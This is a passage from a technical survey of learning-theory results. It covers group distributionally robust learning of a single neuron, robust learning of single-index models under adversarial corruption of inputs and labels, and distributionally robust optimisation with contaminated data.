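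### Doing well on the worst group

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider data from K groups and assume that the learner knows which group each example belongs to. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means minimising the worst loss over a set of distributions. Here, an adversary can change each group's weight, but not the distribution within a group.

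For example, let 90% of the data have labels ReLU(v·x) and the other 10% have labels 2·ReLU(v·x), with Gaussian inputs and v of length 1. The weights 1.1v minimise the average loss, but their loss is 0.005 on the large group and 0.405 on the small one. The weights 1.5v give a loss of 0.125 on both groups, which is the lowest possible value for the larger of the two losses.

The method again alternates between two updates, increasing the weight of high-loss groups and then improving the neuron. It extrapolates the K group weights from their recent changes, whereas the 2024 method extrapolates the gradients that update the neuron's d weights. This takes less memory when K is much smaller than d. Cao and colleagues also report promising results with the update in language-model pretraining.

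Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one holds without a penalty on reweighting, so a single group may receive all the weight. It needs about d/ε² examples from each group. The assumptions on the activation are the same, but the condition on the inputs is stronger. In every group, and for every w, the inputs on which a neuron with weights w is clearly active must extend in all directions. This condition holds for Gaussian and other log-concave inputs with mean zero and equal variance in every direction.

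The squared distance between the learner's weights and the best ones is at most C·OPT_m + ε, where OPT_m is the loss of the best neuron on its worst group. Because the tails are bounded in each group, this also bounds the learner's loss on every group by a constant multiple of OPT_m plus a multiple of ε. The constant depends on the conditions on the inputs and activation, but not on d, K or the size of the penalty.

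One noisy group can make this benchmark uninformative. If the labels in one group are fair coin flips between 0 and 1, OPT_m is at least 0.42, and the theorem allows a loss of that order even on groups that a neuron could fit perfectly.

### When the inputs are corrupted too

In *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026) let an adversary inspect the data and replace a small fraction ε of the examples, both inputs and labels. The remaining examples have standard Gaussian inputs and labels from a noisy teacher whose weight vector v has length 1. In this part, ε means the corrupted fraction.

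Corrupted inputs are harmful because each example's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its input x. An adversary can move the average gradient arbitrarily far by giving a single example a large enough input, and ordinary gradient descent has no protection against this.

To find a starting point, the algorithm forms the vector y·x for each example. Without corruption, the average of y²·x·xᵀ equals

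(s² + E[σ(z)²])·I + E[σ(z)²(z² − 1)]·v vᵀ,

where s² is the noise variance, z is a standard normal variable and I is the identity matrix. If the second coefficient is positive, v is the top eigenvector. This happens when σ(z)² tends to be larger for z far from zero, as it does for the logistic sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, GELU and Swish (another name for SiLU). The activation need not be monotone. A robust version of principal component analysis, which limits the influence of outliers, finds this eigenvector with an error of order ε^(1/4).

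That is close enough if ε is below a certain constant, because the true square loss is convex in a ball around v. At v, the curvature of the loss is at least the smaller of E[σ′(z)²] and E[z²σ′(z)²], and it changes only gradually as w moves away. The ball's radius does not depend on d, because all the quantities in this argument are averages over a single normal variable. The activation must have two continuous derivatives, which excludes the ReLU.

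Inside the ball, the algorithm runs gradient descent with a robust estimate of the mean in place of the ordinary average. This reduces the error in the weights to order s√ε. If 0.01% of the examples are corrupted, the error falls from about 0.1 to about 0.01, ignoring constants and s. The method runs in nearly linear time and, for a fixed ε, needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee has no factor in front of OPT because the clean labels must come from a noisy teacher. Das and colleagues leave open whether the method extends beyond Gaussian inputs. They also suggest agnostic learning as a future direction, since the convex ball exists regardless of how the data are later corrupted. However, the ball's existence depends on the clean labels.

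In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) handle corrupted training data and a later distribution shift together. They assume that the clean data have bounded covariance and estimate the worst-case loss to within order √ε. Their result requires a convex loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, so it does not cover the square loss of a ReLU.
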